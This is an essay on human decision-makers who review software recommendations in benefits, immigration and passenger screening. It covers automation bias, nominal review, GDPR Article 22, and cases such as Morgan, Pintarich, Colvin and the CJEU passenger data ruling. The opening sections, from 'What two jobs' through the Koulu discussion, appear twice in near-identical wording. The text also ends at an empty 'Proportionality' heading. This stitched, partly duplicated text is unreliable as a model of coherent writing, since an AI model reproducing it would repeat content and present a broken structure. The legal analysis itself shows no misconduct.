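# Independent judgement and high-volume review: the two jobs of people who decide on machine recommendations

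## What two jobs is the human decision-maker given?

A benefits officer whose agency uses decision software usually has two jobs. By law, the officer should decide each claim personally, on its own facts. The agency also expects the officer to clear a queue of answers proposed by the software, confirming the good ones and stopping the bad ones before they take effect. Visa officers, recruiters, insurance staff and police analysts can be in the same position. The two jobs are easy to confuse because a single click on "approve" can complete both.

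Each recommendation in the queue is a score, flag, ranking or proposed outcome that the software gives for one case before a person decides. The reviewer is the person who sees the recommendation and must accept, change or reject it.

An invented example helps show the scale of the problem. A benefits office has 20 officers, each with 150 hours a month to review cases. Its review capacity, the total working time available for reviewing cases in a period, is therefore 3,000 hours a month. Software sends the office 12,000 recommendations a month. The agency later extends the software to more kinds of benefit, and the number rises to 48,000 with the same 20 officers. In both periods, 5% of the recommendations are wrong, meaning that the facts or the law do not support the proposed outcome. The officers don't know which ones are wrong.

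### Deciding a case and checking an output

Suppose the software proposes to refuse a claim because the claimant's pay last month was above the limit. An officer deciding the case starts with the claimant's application. She asks about the unusual month and learns that the employer had paid several months of overdue wages at once. She then has to work out how the law treats late wages. An officer checking the output starts with the words "refuse: income above limit". He opens the payroll record, sees that the figure matches and that the software applied the right limit, and confirms the refusal. He checked both correctly, but the refusal may still be unlawful because the law may treat late wages differently.

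The first officer exercised independent judgement, which means reaching a conclusion on the case itself, with the power and willingness to depart from the recommendation. Independent judgement differs from discretion, which is a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes. The rule on late wages may leave her no choice of outcome, but she still needs independent judgement to decide whether the rule applies.

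Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky to describe a long-standing tension for front-line officials who have discretion. They must treat everyone alike by following set rules, but also respond to each person's circumstances. Software appeals to governments partly because it promises consistency. The human decision-maker is then supposed to respond to individual circumstances.

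Not every claim calls for this. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, a study of human oversight in European AI policy, points out that courts and agencies already make many routine decisions that need no discretion. She argues that a human decision-maker matters most in exceptional circumstances that the standard routine does not fit. I think this is right, but it is hard to apply in practice because an officer often discovers that a case is exceptional only by looking into it.

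## What two jobs is the human decision-maker given?

A benefits officer whose agency uses decision software usually has two jobs. Legally, the officer is expected to decide each claim personally, on its own facts. The agency also expects the officer to work through a queue of answers the software has proposed, confirming the good ones and stopping the bad ones before they take effect. Visa officers, recruiters, insurance staff and police analysts can be in the same position. The two jobs are easy to confuse because a single click on "approve" can complete both.

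The software puts recommendations in the queue. Each one is a score, flag, ranking or proposed outcome for a single case, given before a person decides. The reviewer is the person who sees the recommendation and must accept, change or reject it.

In an invented example, a benefits office has 20 officers, each with 150 hours a month to review cases. The office's review capacity is the total of these hours over a given period. The software sends the office 12,000 recommendations a month. Later the agency extends the software to more kinds of benefit, and the number rises to 48,000 with the same 20 officers. In both periods 5% of the recommendations are wrong, meaning that the facts or the law do not support the proposed outcome, but the officers don't know which ones.

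### Deciding a case and checking an output

Suppose the software proposes to refuse a claim because the claimant's pay last month was above the limit. An officer deciding the case starts with the claimant's application, asks about the unusual month, and learns that the employer had paid several months of overdue wages at once. She then has to work out how the law treats late wages. An officer checking the output starts with "refuse: income above limit". He opens the payroll record, sees that the figure matches and that the software applied the right limit, and confirms the refusal. It may still be unlawful, even though he made no mistake in what he checked.

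The officer who asked about the wages exercised independent judgement, which means reaching a conclusion on the case itself, with the power and willingness to depart from the recommendation. This differs from discretion, which is a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes. The rule on late wages may leave her no discretion, but she still needs independent judgement to find out that the rule applies.

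Front-line officials who do have discretion have long had to treat everyone alike by following set rules while also responding to each person's circumstances. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky to describe this tension. Software appeals to governments partly because it promises consistency, and the human decision-maker is then supposed to respond to individual circumstances.

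Not every claim needs independent judgement. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, points out that courts and agencies already make many routine decisions that need no discretion. She argues that the human element becomes decisive when circumstances are exceptional and the standard routine does not fit. That seems right, but an officer often discovers that a case is exceptional only by looking into it. Software could do some of the sorting. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Union's data protection supervisor, recommends that a welfare system alert an officer when, for example, income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. The paper also warns that such systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities.

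Checking a recommendation means testing whether it is lawful, proportionate and accurate. It is lawful if the law permits both the outcome and the use of data in this case. It is proportionate if the aim justifies the harm to the person and no milder measure would do. It is accurate if the facts and the inference behind it are right. An officer can do much of this checking on screen, but some of it requires going back to the claimant, as with the late wages.

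The two jobs also need different information. An officer needs the file, the law and the claimant's own account to decide a case. To check the machine's recommendation, the officer also needs to know which data the machine used, how it got from them to the result, and where it tends to go wrong. An experienced caseworker may know benefits law thoroughly but not know that the software misreads irregular pay. Green found that policies demanding serious human oversight tend to require reviewers both to understand how the algorithm works and to weigh everything else relevant to the decision.

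The two jobs also have different measures of success. An independent decision is good if its reasons hold for the particular claimant, whether or not it agrees with the software. Koulu treats giving reasons as the main way a decision-maker shows that the parties' arguments received real consideration, above all when the outcome goes against them. For checking, the natural measure is the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch. Offices find it easier to count the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject, but this doesn't show whether those recommendations were wrong. If 5% of the software's recommendations were wrong, officers who changed 5% at random would have an override rate equal to the error rate and would miss nearly all the errors. Discretion makes detection harder to measure. If the law allows two outcomes and the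 software proposes one, an officer who would have chosen the other has no error to detect, yet the claimant's result depends on whether the officer considered the choice.

Independent judgement takes as long as the case requires, which might be five minutes, or most of a day if the claimant has to send documents. In high-volume review, the number of items and the available hours fix the average time per item before anyone opens a file. Koulu reports an argument by the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy that the apparent inefficiencies of court procedure, such as its pauses and silences, may give a decision-maker room to use discretion. The argument is about courts and has no measurements behind it, but the conflict it describes is real, because a manager responsible for the queue has good reason to treat the same pauses as backlog.

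Nominal review and automation bias can occur when clearing the queue takes priority over independent judgement. Nominal review, often called rubber-stamping, is approval without real consideration. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Green divides it into omission errors, in which the officer fails to act because the software raised no alert, and commission errors, in which the officer follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, such as payslips in the file. Nominal review and automation bias often occur together, but they have different causes. An officer with four minutes per case may rubber-stamp recommendations while completely distrusting the software. Officers may also defer to the software when they have plenty of time to check its output.

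### Why lawmakers put a person there

The idea entered data protection law in France. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces it to the scandal over SAFARI, a government database project that would have linked the state's records on each citizen through a single identifier. A 1976 government bill prohibited fully automated decisions by courts and public administrations. Before the law passed in 1978, the legislature extended the prohibition to private organisations. It also barred courts from using software that merely supported a decision, so French judges decided cases without any machine output to check.

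The French legislators were mostly looking ahead, though their report mentioned "crime coefficients" in the United States. They accepted that human decisions are fallible too. But they worried that decisions might lose their "humane character" and that officials would take "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", so they wanted someone to answer for the result.

When the European Commission drafted a data protection directive in 1990, it added a concern for the person affected by a decision. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the Commission's explanation that people lose the capacity to influence decisions about them if institutions decide solely on the basis of a "data shadow", the image of a person that stored records make up. Bygrave also sees a concern for human dignity in the drafting history. By 1992 the Commission was worried about the reviewer too. It wrote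 that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to a computer's result because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility. Although the Commission was proposing human judgement as the remedy, its warning is a fair description of automation bias.

More recent policies focus more on correcting errors. By the time Green surveyed them, algorithms in welfare, policing and criminal justice had produced high error rates and biased results, and governments hoped that a person in the process would catch the mistakes without losing the software's speed and consistency.

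These reasons do not all support the same job. Correcting errors requires checking, and its success depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches. Dignity and participation require someone to consider the claimant's own circumstances, which is part of deciding. A claimant who is correctly refused after a nominal review has lost nothing on the error-correction view, but on the dignity view she has lost the individual consideration the law was supposed to give her. Responsibility belongs to both jobs, so it is awkward to hold the person who signs responsible when they had time for only one.

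### From the 1995 Directive to the present rules

The final 1995 Directive extended the French idea to every member state in a weaker form. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if it rested "solely" on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The right had exceptions, and states could leave it to individuals to invoke it. On Bygrave's reading, a successful objection obliged the organisation to review critically the criteria behind the decision, but not to change them. Someone who objected might therefore get a review of the machine's criteria but no new decision on their case.

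The word "solely" has caused problems ever since, because if any human involvement were enough to escape the rule, a person could just click to approve the machine's result. Bygrave argued that the rule also covers a decision formally made by a person if nobody actively assessed that result. Following this reasoning, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, even if someone clicked to approve it. Human involvement is meaningful when the person is active enough, and has enough authority, for the law to treat the decision as theirs. A review could meet this legal definition and still catch few errors. The EDPS uses "meaningful" somewhat differently, for involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and calls oversight "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes.

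The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that replaced the Directive in 2018, kept the word "solely". Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", again with exceptions. Where the exception rests on a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Djeffal records that the European Parliament had wanted a much stricter rule for profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Its draft covered significant decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and required a human assessment with an explanation. The word "predominantly" was dropped during the negotiations. It would have mattered a great deal to an office like the invented one, where software proposes every outcome and officers confirm most of them.

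Many countries outside the EU have since adopted similar rules. Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policy texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. Canada's directive on automated decisions, one of the 14 that stress discretion, requires a human to make the final decision where the likely impact is high.

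Several of these texts treat the two jobs as one. The developer of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, advised that staff should "use their professional judgment and override the computed risk as appropriate", which combines judging the defendant with correcting the score. The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI similarly combined two different tasks, validating a proposed rejection of benefits and deciding to reject. As Koulu describes it, the paper listed human review and validation of a system's output as one form of oversight, and gave as its example that a human would always take the decision to reject a social security application.

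The European rule may change again. The Commission has proposed amending Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of revisions to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament's position is expected around February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 applies as it stands.

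## What does the law mean by deciding for oneself?

Article 22 matters most to people whose cases no official really considered. If an officer signed the refusal, the person usually has to rely on older rules of public law. Since 5 February 2026, for example, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has provided safeguards much like those in the EU's Article 22 when a significant decision rests solely on automated processing. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it.

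The older duties developed around officials who worked from paper files. Koulu describes the balance behind them, in which officials get enough freedom to fit the law to the case, while procedure and accountability limit that freedom. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, noted that the courts had not yet applied these duties to officials who over-rely on software. Much of what lawyers say about machine recommendations therefore relies on cases about other things.

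### Fettering, dictation and delegation

An official fetters a discretion by applying a rule so rigidly that nothing a claimant could say would change the result. The leading British case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A 1966 Act allowed the Board of Trade to make grants towards new industrial plant, and the Board had decided to pay nothing for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords accepted the £25 rule. Lord Reid said that an authority facing "a multitude of similar applications" will almost certainly develop a policy precise enough to call a rule. He saw no objection as long as the authority was always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, though it need not hold an oral hearing. The company lost on this point because the officials had carefully considered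 everything it put to them.

Software that applies a cut-off to thousands of claims is much like the £25 rule. Suppose the law lets an officer waive repayment of an overpaid benefit, and the software recommends full recovery whenever the claimant has savings above a certain sum. The officer may follow that recommendation nearly every time. But if a claimant writes that the savings are for a funeral next week, the officer has to consider whether that makes a difference. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that an official who unreflectively follows a machine's prompt could be fettering discretion. Uniform results alone would not show fettering, since the Board of Trade's results were uniform too.

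Dictation is a related fault, in which the official gives way to someone else's opinion. In *Lavender* (1970), an English case that Kazim and Tomlinson cite on fettering, the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had, in effect, decided the appeal. An officer who studies the file and agrees with the software is not acting under dictation, but one who follows an office instruction to confirm every refusal above a certain risk score would come much closer to it.

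Under the rule on delegation, an official who holds a statutory power normally can't hand it to someone else without authority. Ministers hold far more powers than they could exercise personally, so English courts developed the *Carltona* principle, named after a 1943 case about the requisition of a factory. It treats a civil servant's decision in the minister's name as the minister's own, with no need for formal delegation. In *R v Skinner* (1968) the Court of Appeal held that a minister did not have to give personal attention to breath-testing equipment, although its accuracy mattered to every motorist.

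*Carltona* therefore assumes that some official will decide, but doesn't require a particular person to do so. Software is not an official, so an agency that wants a program to make decisions probably needs legislation to authorise it. Without that legislation, an office cannot safely treat the officer's approval as a formality, because the officer is the only one in the process with the power to decide.

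### Relevant matters and reasonable inquiries

An official with an open mind and full authority can still decide unlawfully by leaving out something that matters. Kazim and Tomlinson argue that relying solely on a machine's prompt might breach the duty to take account of relevant considerations, though they note that the doctrine's scope is limited. If a risk score leaves out a relevant factor, an officer who relies on the score leaves it out too. An accurate output can also mislead an officer who uses it for the wrong purpose, such as refusing claims based on a score the agency designed for choosing which claims to audit.

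Sometimes the person deciding needs a fact that is not in the file. The duty to look for it comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976, in which a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. As Huq explains, Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without those teachers.

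The officer who confirmed "refuse: income above limit" could fail on both counts. He asked whether the payroll figure matched, when the legal question was whether the claimant was entitled to the benefit. If he had asked the right question, he would have seen that he needed to know why one month's pay was so high.

Claimants do not win these cases easily, however. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said that it is primarily for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed, even if more inquiries would have been sensible. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider the discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

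Huq wants courts to extend the duty to the AI system, so that an authority whose officials rely on a recommendation must make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How much it must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily the officials rely on the system. Huq reports that the administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts whether the present standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the present standard is adequate, because if an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become so central that deciding without it is irrational.

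None of these three cases was about software, so Huq is extending them. The extension seems reasonable, and it would suit high-volume work better than one might expect, because an agency can test a system once and use the results for thousands of claims. But the agency could test its software thoroughly and still leave officers no time to ask about one claimant's wages. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. If the agency's tests showed that the software misreads irregular pay and nobody told the officers, the agency would have information that the person deciding lacked.

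Courts may expect decision-makers to inquire further when someone's liberty is at stake. In *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, Kumar-Banerjee (2026) interprets a recent British ruling on immigration detention as giving the Home Secretary a more demanding duty of inquiry, in certain cases, than lawyers had thought.

### Considering the evidence in person

American law on this point starts with *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over the maximum rates that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the rates under a statute that required a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony, an Acting Secretary heard the oral argument, and the Secretary signed the order. The agents alleged that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence, had not considered their briefs, and knew about the case only from talking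 to his staff. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agents could try to prove their allegations and, if they succeeded, have the order set aside.

By "hear" he meant consider. The argument could be in writing, and assistants could investigate, take evidence, and sift and analyse it. The Secretary could also have assigned the whole job to the Assistant Secretary. But the Court rejected splitting the job so that one official heard the case and another, who had considered neither the evidence nor the argument, made the findings.

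Using software to summarise a claimant's file is like having an assistant do it, and nothing in *Morgan* forbids an officer to do so. An officer who sees only the proposed outcome seems closer to what the agents alleged the Secretary did. The hard case is an officer who reads the machine's summary carefully but never opens the documents behind it. The Court required the decider to "consider and appraise the evidence", but did not say how much of the original record that meant. Its ruling also depended on a statute that required a full hearing, in a proceeding that resembled a trial, so it does not automatically extend to a routine benefits claim.

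When the case went back to the lower court, the Secretary answered written questions and testified, along with several of his assistants. The district court then found that the hearing had been adequate, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted when the dispute returned in 1938. The Court largely ended this kind of questioning in a later round of the litigation, *United States v. Morgan* (1941). It held that the trial court should not have let the agents depose the Secretary or question him about how he reached his conclusions, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with subordinates.

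Under the two rulings, the official must consider the evidence, but a person who suspects that he did not will seldom get to ask him about it.

### A decision without a mental process

An Australian tax officer did give evidence about his own thinking, and it helped the government. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The officer handling the request, Mr Celantano, spoke to both men. On 8 December he entered some details into a "template bulk issue letter", and the system generated and sent a letter that he had not read. The letter stated that the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this payout figure included interest. Pintarich's bank lent him the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office later said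 that it had issued the letter in error, and it agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest.

Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not decide again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two to one. All three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle both the tax and the interest. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the date of payment but not about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive it. The two justices therefore concluded that the letter was not a decision on the interest.

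The majority accepted that this might look unfair and that people might no longer feel able to rely on official letters, but thought it was unlikely to happen often. They said their general account of a decision might not fit every legal issue. They also refused to let Pintarich argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on it after he had relied on it, because he had not raised either argument at trial.

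Justice Kerr dissented. He would have looked at whether an authorised officer was doing his normal job and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. Celantano had authority and meant to send a letter, which Kerr saw as no different from signing a mistyped letter without checking it. He thought it would upset basic principles if officials could disown a decision because what they sent differed from what they thought. The expectation of a human mental process, he wrote, "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and some statutes, such as the Business Names Registration Act 2011, expressly let a computer program decide for an agency. He therefore also doubted that cases like this would stay rare.

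Kerr's argument about reliance is stronger than the majority's, because a claimant can see only the letter. But the majority's test could sometimes help claimants. If an officer clicked "approve" on a machine's refusal without reaching any conclusion about the claim, the claimant could argue that the application is still undecided. An agency could use the same argument to withdraw an award.

An ordinary nominal review might still pass the test. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, whereas an officer who glances at "refuse: income above limit" and thinks "that looks right" has reached one, if only just. The trial judge referred to "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", which seems to require more than a glance, but neither court had to decide how much thought is enough.

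### Can the volume of cases breach the duty?

Judges have long accepted that the volume of cases affects how officials work. Lord Reid allowed precise rules partly because large authorities receive so many similar applications, and Kerr observed that the number of requests to waive interest made delegation necessary in practice. In *Morgan*, however, Hughes conceded that the duty to consider the evidence might be onerous but said that it was inseparable from the power to decide.

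A dispute at the US Social Security Administration tested the question more directly. In October 2007 its chief administrative law judge set a goal of 500 to 700 "legally sufficient" decisions a year for each judge who hears disability claims. At the time, 56% of these judges were deciding fewer than 500. Their union sued in 2013, arguing that the goal was really a quota enforced through discipline. According to BenefitsPRO's *Judges sue Social Security over case quotas* (2013), the union said in its complaint that the requirement averaged more than two cases a workday, violated the judges' independence and denied applicants due process, meaning fair legal procedure.

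The judges argued that a judge who was short of time would award benefits in some cases that deserved refusal. Refusing benefits takes longer than awarding them, because a claimant can appeal a refusal to a court and the judge therefore has to write it with more care. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (2015), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted evidence that the judges who decided the most cases also awarded benefits in the highest share of them.

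The union still lost. Judge Posner held that a higher quota was a change in working conditions, which the judges could challenge only under civil service law, and that this law did not prohibit it. The statute protecting their independence gave no remedy for the incidental and unintended effects of a genuine production quota. The result would have been different if the agency had set the quota to get more awards. Posner compared the judges to a worker on a poultry line who has less time to debone each chicken when the conveyor belt speeds up, and so does worse work without losing any independence.

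The comparison seems weak, because a chicken has no right to a hearing. Posner himself wrote that if the agency limited hearings to 15 minutes purely for efficiency, the effect on independence might be great enough to raise a serious issue of due process. In the invented benefits office, reviewers have 3,000 hours for 12,000 recommendations, which is 15 minutes each, and under four minutes each after the expansion. This is only a rough comparison, because reviewing a file is not the same as holding a hearing, but it suggests how far high-volume review can exceed the pace that troubled Posner.

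Judge Ripple agreed with the result but thought that courts had no jurisdiction over such claims, whatever the agency's motive. He wrote that officials could still defeat Congress's purpose in protecting judges by burdening them too heavily. Congress had apparently kept that problem for itself, he wrote, though a litigant might be able to raise it as a matter of due process.

Judges brought the suit in *Colvin*, and the court never decided whether the refusal of a particular claim would be invalid because a judge had rushed it. The agency's target has stayed controversial. NOSSCR, an organisation of lawyers and others who represent claimants, has circulated an account of a later government watchdog report that said the agency should review whether the goals were reasonable.

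The judges' account of time pressure may be the part of the case that applies most readily to other settings. They said it pushes a decision-maker towards whichever outcome takes less work to justify, which in their disability cases was an award. For an officer with a queue of machine recommendations, that outcome is usually whatever the software proposed.

### Proving that an official did not think

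Before claimants can suspect that a review was nominal, they have to know that a machine was involved. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware of AI that affects them, and that the systems are opaque.

A claimant cannot tell from the decision letter whether the officer spent an hour on the claim or a few seconds. In the 1936 *Morgan* ruling, the Court refused to treat the Secretary's statement that he had given the record "careful consideration" as conclusive, since an official could then satisfy the law just by saying so. But the 1941 ruling kept the agents from questioning the Secretary, the one person who knew how he had reached his decision. In *Pintarich* the officer did testify, and the tax office used his evidence to avoid being bound by its own letter, but an agency defending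 a refusal has no reason to offer such evidence.

Written reasons can help, but officials don't always have to give them. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases* describes a case in which the British boxing authorities could refuse a manager's licence without giving even the gist of their reasons. It also summarises *Padfield* (1968), in which the House of Lords said that a court may infer that a minister had no good reason for his decision if all the apparent reasons favoured the opposite one and he gave no explanation. That inference would help few benefits claimants, because their cases are rarely so one-sided and software can supply a standard reason for every refusal.

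Kazim and Tomlinson think over-reliance is more likely to show up in patterns across many cases than in anything an official admits. They give the example of a triage system in which every claim flagged as high risk ends in an adverse decision. The government would have to collect such data in enough detail and publish it, but they warn that claimants cannot count on either.

Even good data may not settle the matter. Suppose the invented office's records show that officers confirmed 97% of 12,000 recommendations and changed the other 360. If 600 recommendations were wrong, at least 240 errors got through. The claimant can calculate this only if they know the error rate, which the agency may not know either. No percentage can show whether an officer thought about a particular claim.

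For these reasons, a claimant usually does better to argue that an official missed a relevant fact than that the official did not think for themselves. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that if an official overlooked a relevant consideration, a court can deal with the omission without deciding whether automation bias caused it. The claimant with the late wages can show that she reported them, that they mattered in law, and that the refusal did not mention them. If she never had the chance to report them, she can argue that the officer should have asked, but she must then meet the demanding *Tameside* standard.

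## What does it take to check lawfulness, proportionality and accuracy?

A claimant who sues over a missed fact is asking a judge to check, months later, what the officer should have checked before confirming the refusal. The officer has to check lawfulness, proportionality and accuracy separately, and the machine's output helps much more with some parts of these checks than with others.

| Check | Questions for the reviewer | Information needed | What the output usually supplies |
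| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Are the recorded facts true, and about this person? Do they support the inference? | Original documents, a second source, the person's own account, known faults of the system | The result, sometimes with the data used and a confidence score |
| Lawfulness | Does the law allow this outcome on these facts? Does it allow this use of the data? Did the system apply a forbidden criterion? | The legal rule, the system's criteria, the source of the data and its permitted uses | A short reason, such as "income above limit" |
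| Proportionality | How much would the outcome harm this person? Does the aim justify that? Would something milder do? | The person's circumstances, the available alternatives, how much the aim matters here | Almost nothing |

An office can shorten all three checks by settling in advance whatever is the same in every case, but it risks also cutting the part that differs from person to person.

### The airline passenger ruling

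The EU's Court of Justice dealt with all three checks in a case about airline passengers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a passenger information unit in the country concerned. The unit's computers compare the data with databases and with criteria officials set in advance to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff review each match and pass those they confirm to the police or other authorities, which decide what to do. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the law that put the directive into effect in Belgium.

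The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly. The court relied on a European Commission document about matches in 2018 and 2019. When staff reviewed these individually, at least five out of six of the people identified turned out to be false matches. The court accepted that so many errors could limit the system's suitability, but still found it suitable because the matching had already identified some passengers who posed a risk and because people checked the results. It held that suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification".

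EDRi objected in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that this error rate should itself have been ample evidence that the matching was unsuitable. I think the objection is strongest for the loss of privacy, which review cannot undo. Even a perfect reviewer has to look closely at the booking data of each falsely matched passenger. The court noted that such data, taken together, can reveal someone's travel habits, relationships, finances and even state of health.

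The figure also shows how much the reviewer's task depends on the error rate. A passenger unit that approved every match would be wrong at least five times for each time it was right, and the authorities receiving the matches would probably notice. The invented benefits office would be right 95% of the time if it did the same, so it would be much harder to see that it wasn't checking.

### Accuracy

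The court observed that some error is unavoidable because automated matching uses unverified personal data. A reviewer can find a calculation mistake or a misread field by comparing the output with the same data, but finding a false record requires evidence that the machine did not produce.

A match can also be technically correct but misleading. Suppose a traveller reports a passport stolen, finds it in a drawer and flies with it. The passport number is in the police database, but the traveller is not a thief. The reviewer can find this out only from the authority that issued the passport or from the traveller.

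According to a later Bundestag paper, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*, Germany's system processed data on about 153 million passengers in 2024. Comparing this data with databases produced 207,409 technical matches, or about one for every 740 passengers. Staff reviewed the matches and passed about 90,000 to the border authorities. They dropped more than half, which suggests that they were not simply approving whatever the system matched.

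The figures don't show how many of the 90,000 matches were correct. heise online's *BKA*, a news report on the same year, reports 1,525 arrests, along with several thousand other measures such as surveillance and 397 refusals of entry. It also reports 67,059 transmissions from searches for objects rather than people, and says nobody has evaluated what happened after those. If they are part of the 90,000, the outcome is unknown for about three-quarters of the matches that passed review. These numbers are not directly comparable with the "five out of six" figure, which covered matches against the criteria as well as the databases.

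Reviewers of matches can't find passengers whom the system should have flagged but didn't, because they see only the flagged ones. To estimate how many the system misses, an office also has to investigate a sample of unflagged passengers.

The EDPS recommends that systems give reviewers a confidence score and a clear rationale for each result. Both would help a reviewer decide where to look first. But a confidence score comes from the same data and model as the result, so a system that misreads irregular pay may still give its result a high score. A better way to save time is to test the system by type of case and tell reviewers where it goes wrong. The office could then let an officer accept an ordinary monthly wage when two independent sources show the same amount, and require a call to the claimant when the pay is irregular. Two screens that both draw on the employer's return would count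 as one source.

### Lawfulness

An accurate match may still be unlawful to use. The CJEU held, for example, that the booking data may include only the passenger's own contact details. If a friend booked the ticket, the friend's phone number should not be in the system, even if the number is correct and would help an investigation.

The reviewer also has to check which suspected offence the match relates to. The directive covers only terrorism and serious crime, and the court limited it further to offences with an objective link, even an indirect one, to air travel. Using a flight to escape prosecution could count as such a link. The court expected reviewers in particular to apply this limit, but they can't do so if the screen shows a risk score and no suspected offence.

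The law also forbids basing the criteria on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health. Even neutrally worded criteria are unlawful if they put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The criteria can refer to how people behave when preparing for or taking a flight, if experience suggests that the behaviour is linked to the crimes in question.

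The court also read the requirement of "pre-determined" criteria as ruling out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. Individual review could then become redundant, and the passenger might lose any effective way to challenge the result in court. The ruling concerns one directive and doesn't ban machine learning in benefits offices, but its reasoning applies to any reviewer who has to confirm that a result is lawful without being able to find out what produced it.

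According to the court, reviewers need criteria of their own as well as sight of the system's criteria. Member states must make sure that each unit sets clear, precise and objective criteria for the review. These have to help staff verify whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in the relevant crimes and whether the automated processing is free of discrimination. The unit must not pass the match on if the review turns up nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, or if it gives staff reason to believe that the results are discriminatory.

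The court wanted objective criteria mainly because there were many false matches and because practice should be uniform, so that a passenger's chances do not depend on which member of staff opens the file. Written criteria also let others check the reviewers. The unit must keep records of the individual review as well as the automated processing, so that others can verify its lawfulness. A judge who hears a challenge must be able to examine the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the system's criteria and how the programs work.

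The person affected gets somewhat less. The authorities don't have to reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must make sure the person can understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, the court seems to have introduced a duty to notify people of positive matches. If so, this would ease the problem of people never learning that a machine was involved.

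The case then returned to Belgium, where the Constitutional Court's *Judgment 131/2023* (2023) annulled part of the passenger law and upheld the rest on condition that the authorities interpret it in a certain way.

This scheme seems unrealistic in expecting reviewers to detect indirect discrimination. A reviewer looking at a single match can spot a criterion that mentions religion, but can hardly see that a neutral criterion flags far too many people of one religion, because that pattern appears only across many matches. It makes more sense for the organisation to test the criteria for indirect discrimination and give reviewers the results. The court partly provides for this by also expecting data protection officers and national supervisory authorities to monitor the system. An office can shorten the lawfulness check considerably in this way, because the criteria and the permitted uses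 of data are the same for thousands of cases. The reviewer still has to check whether the rule fits the facts of each case.

### Proportionality

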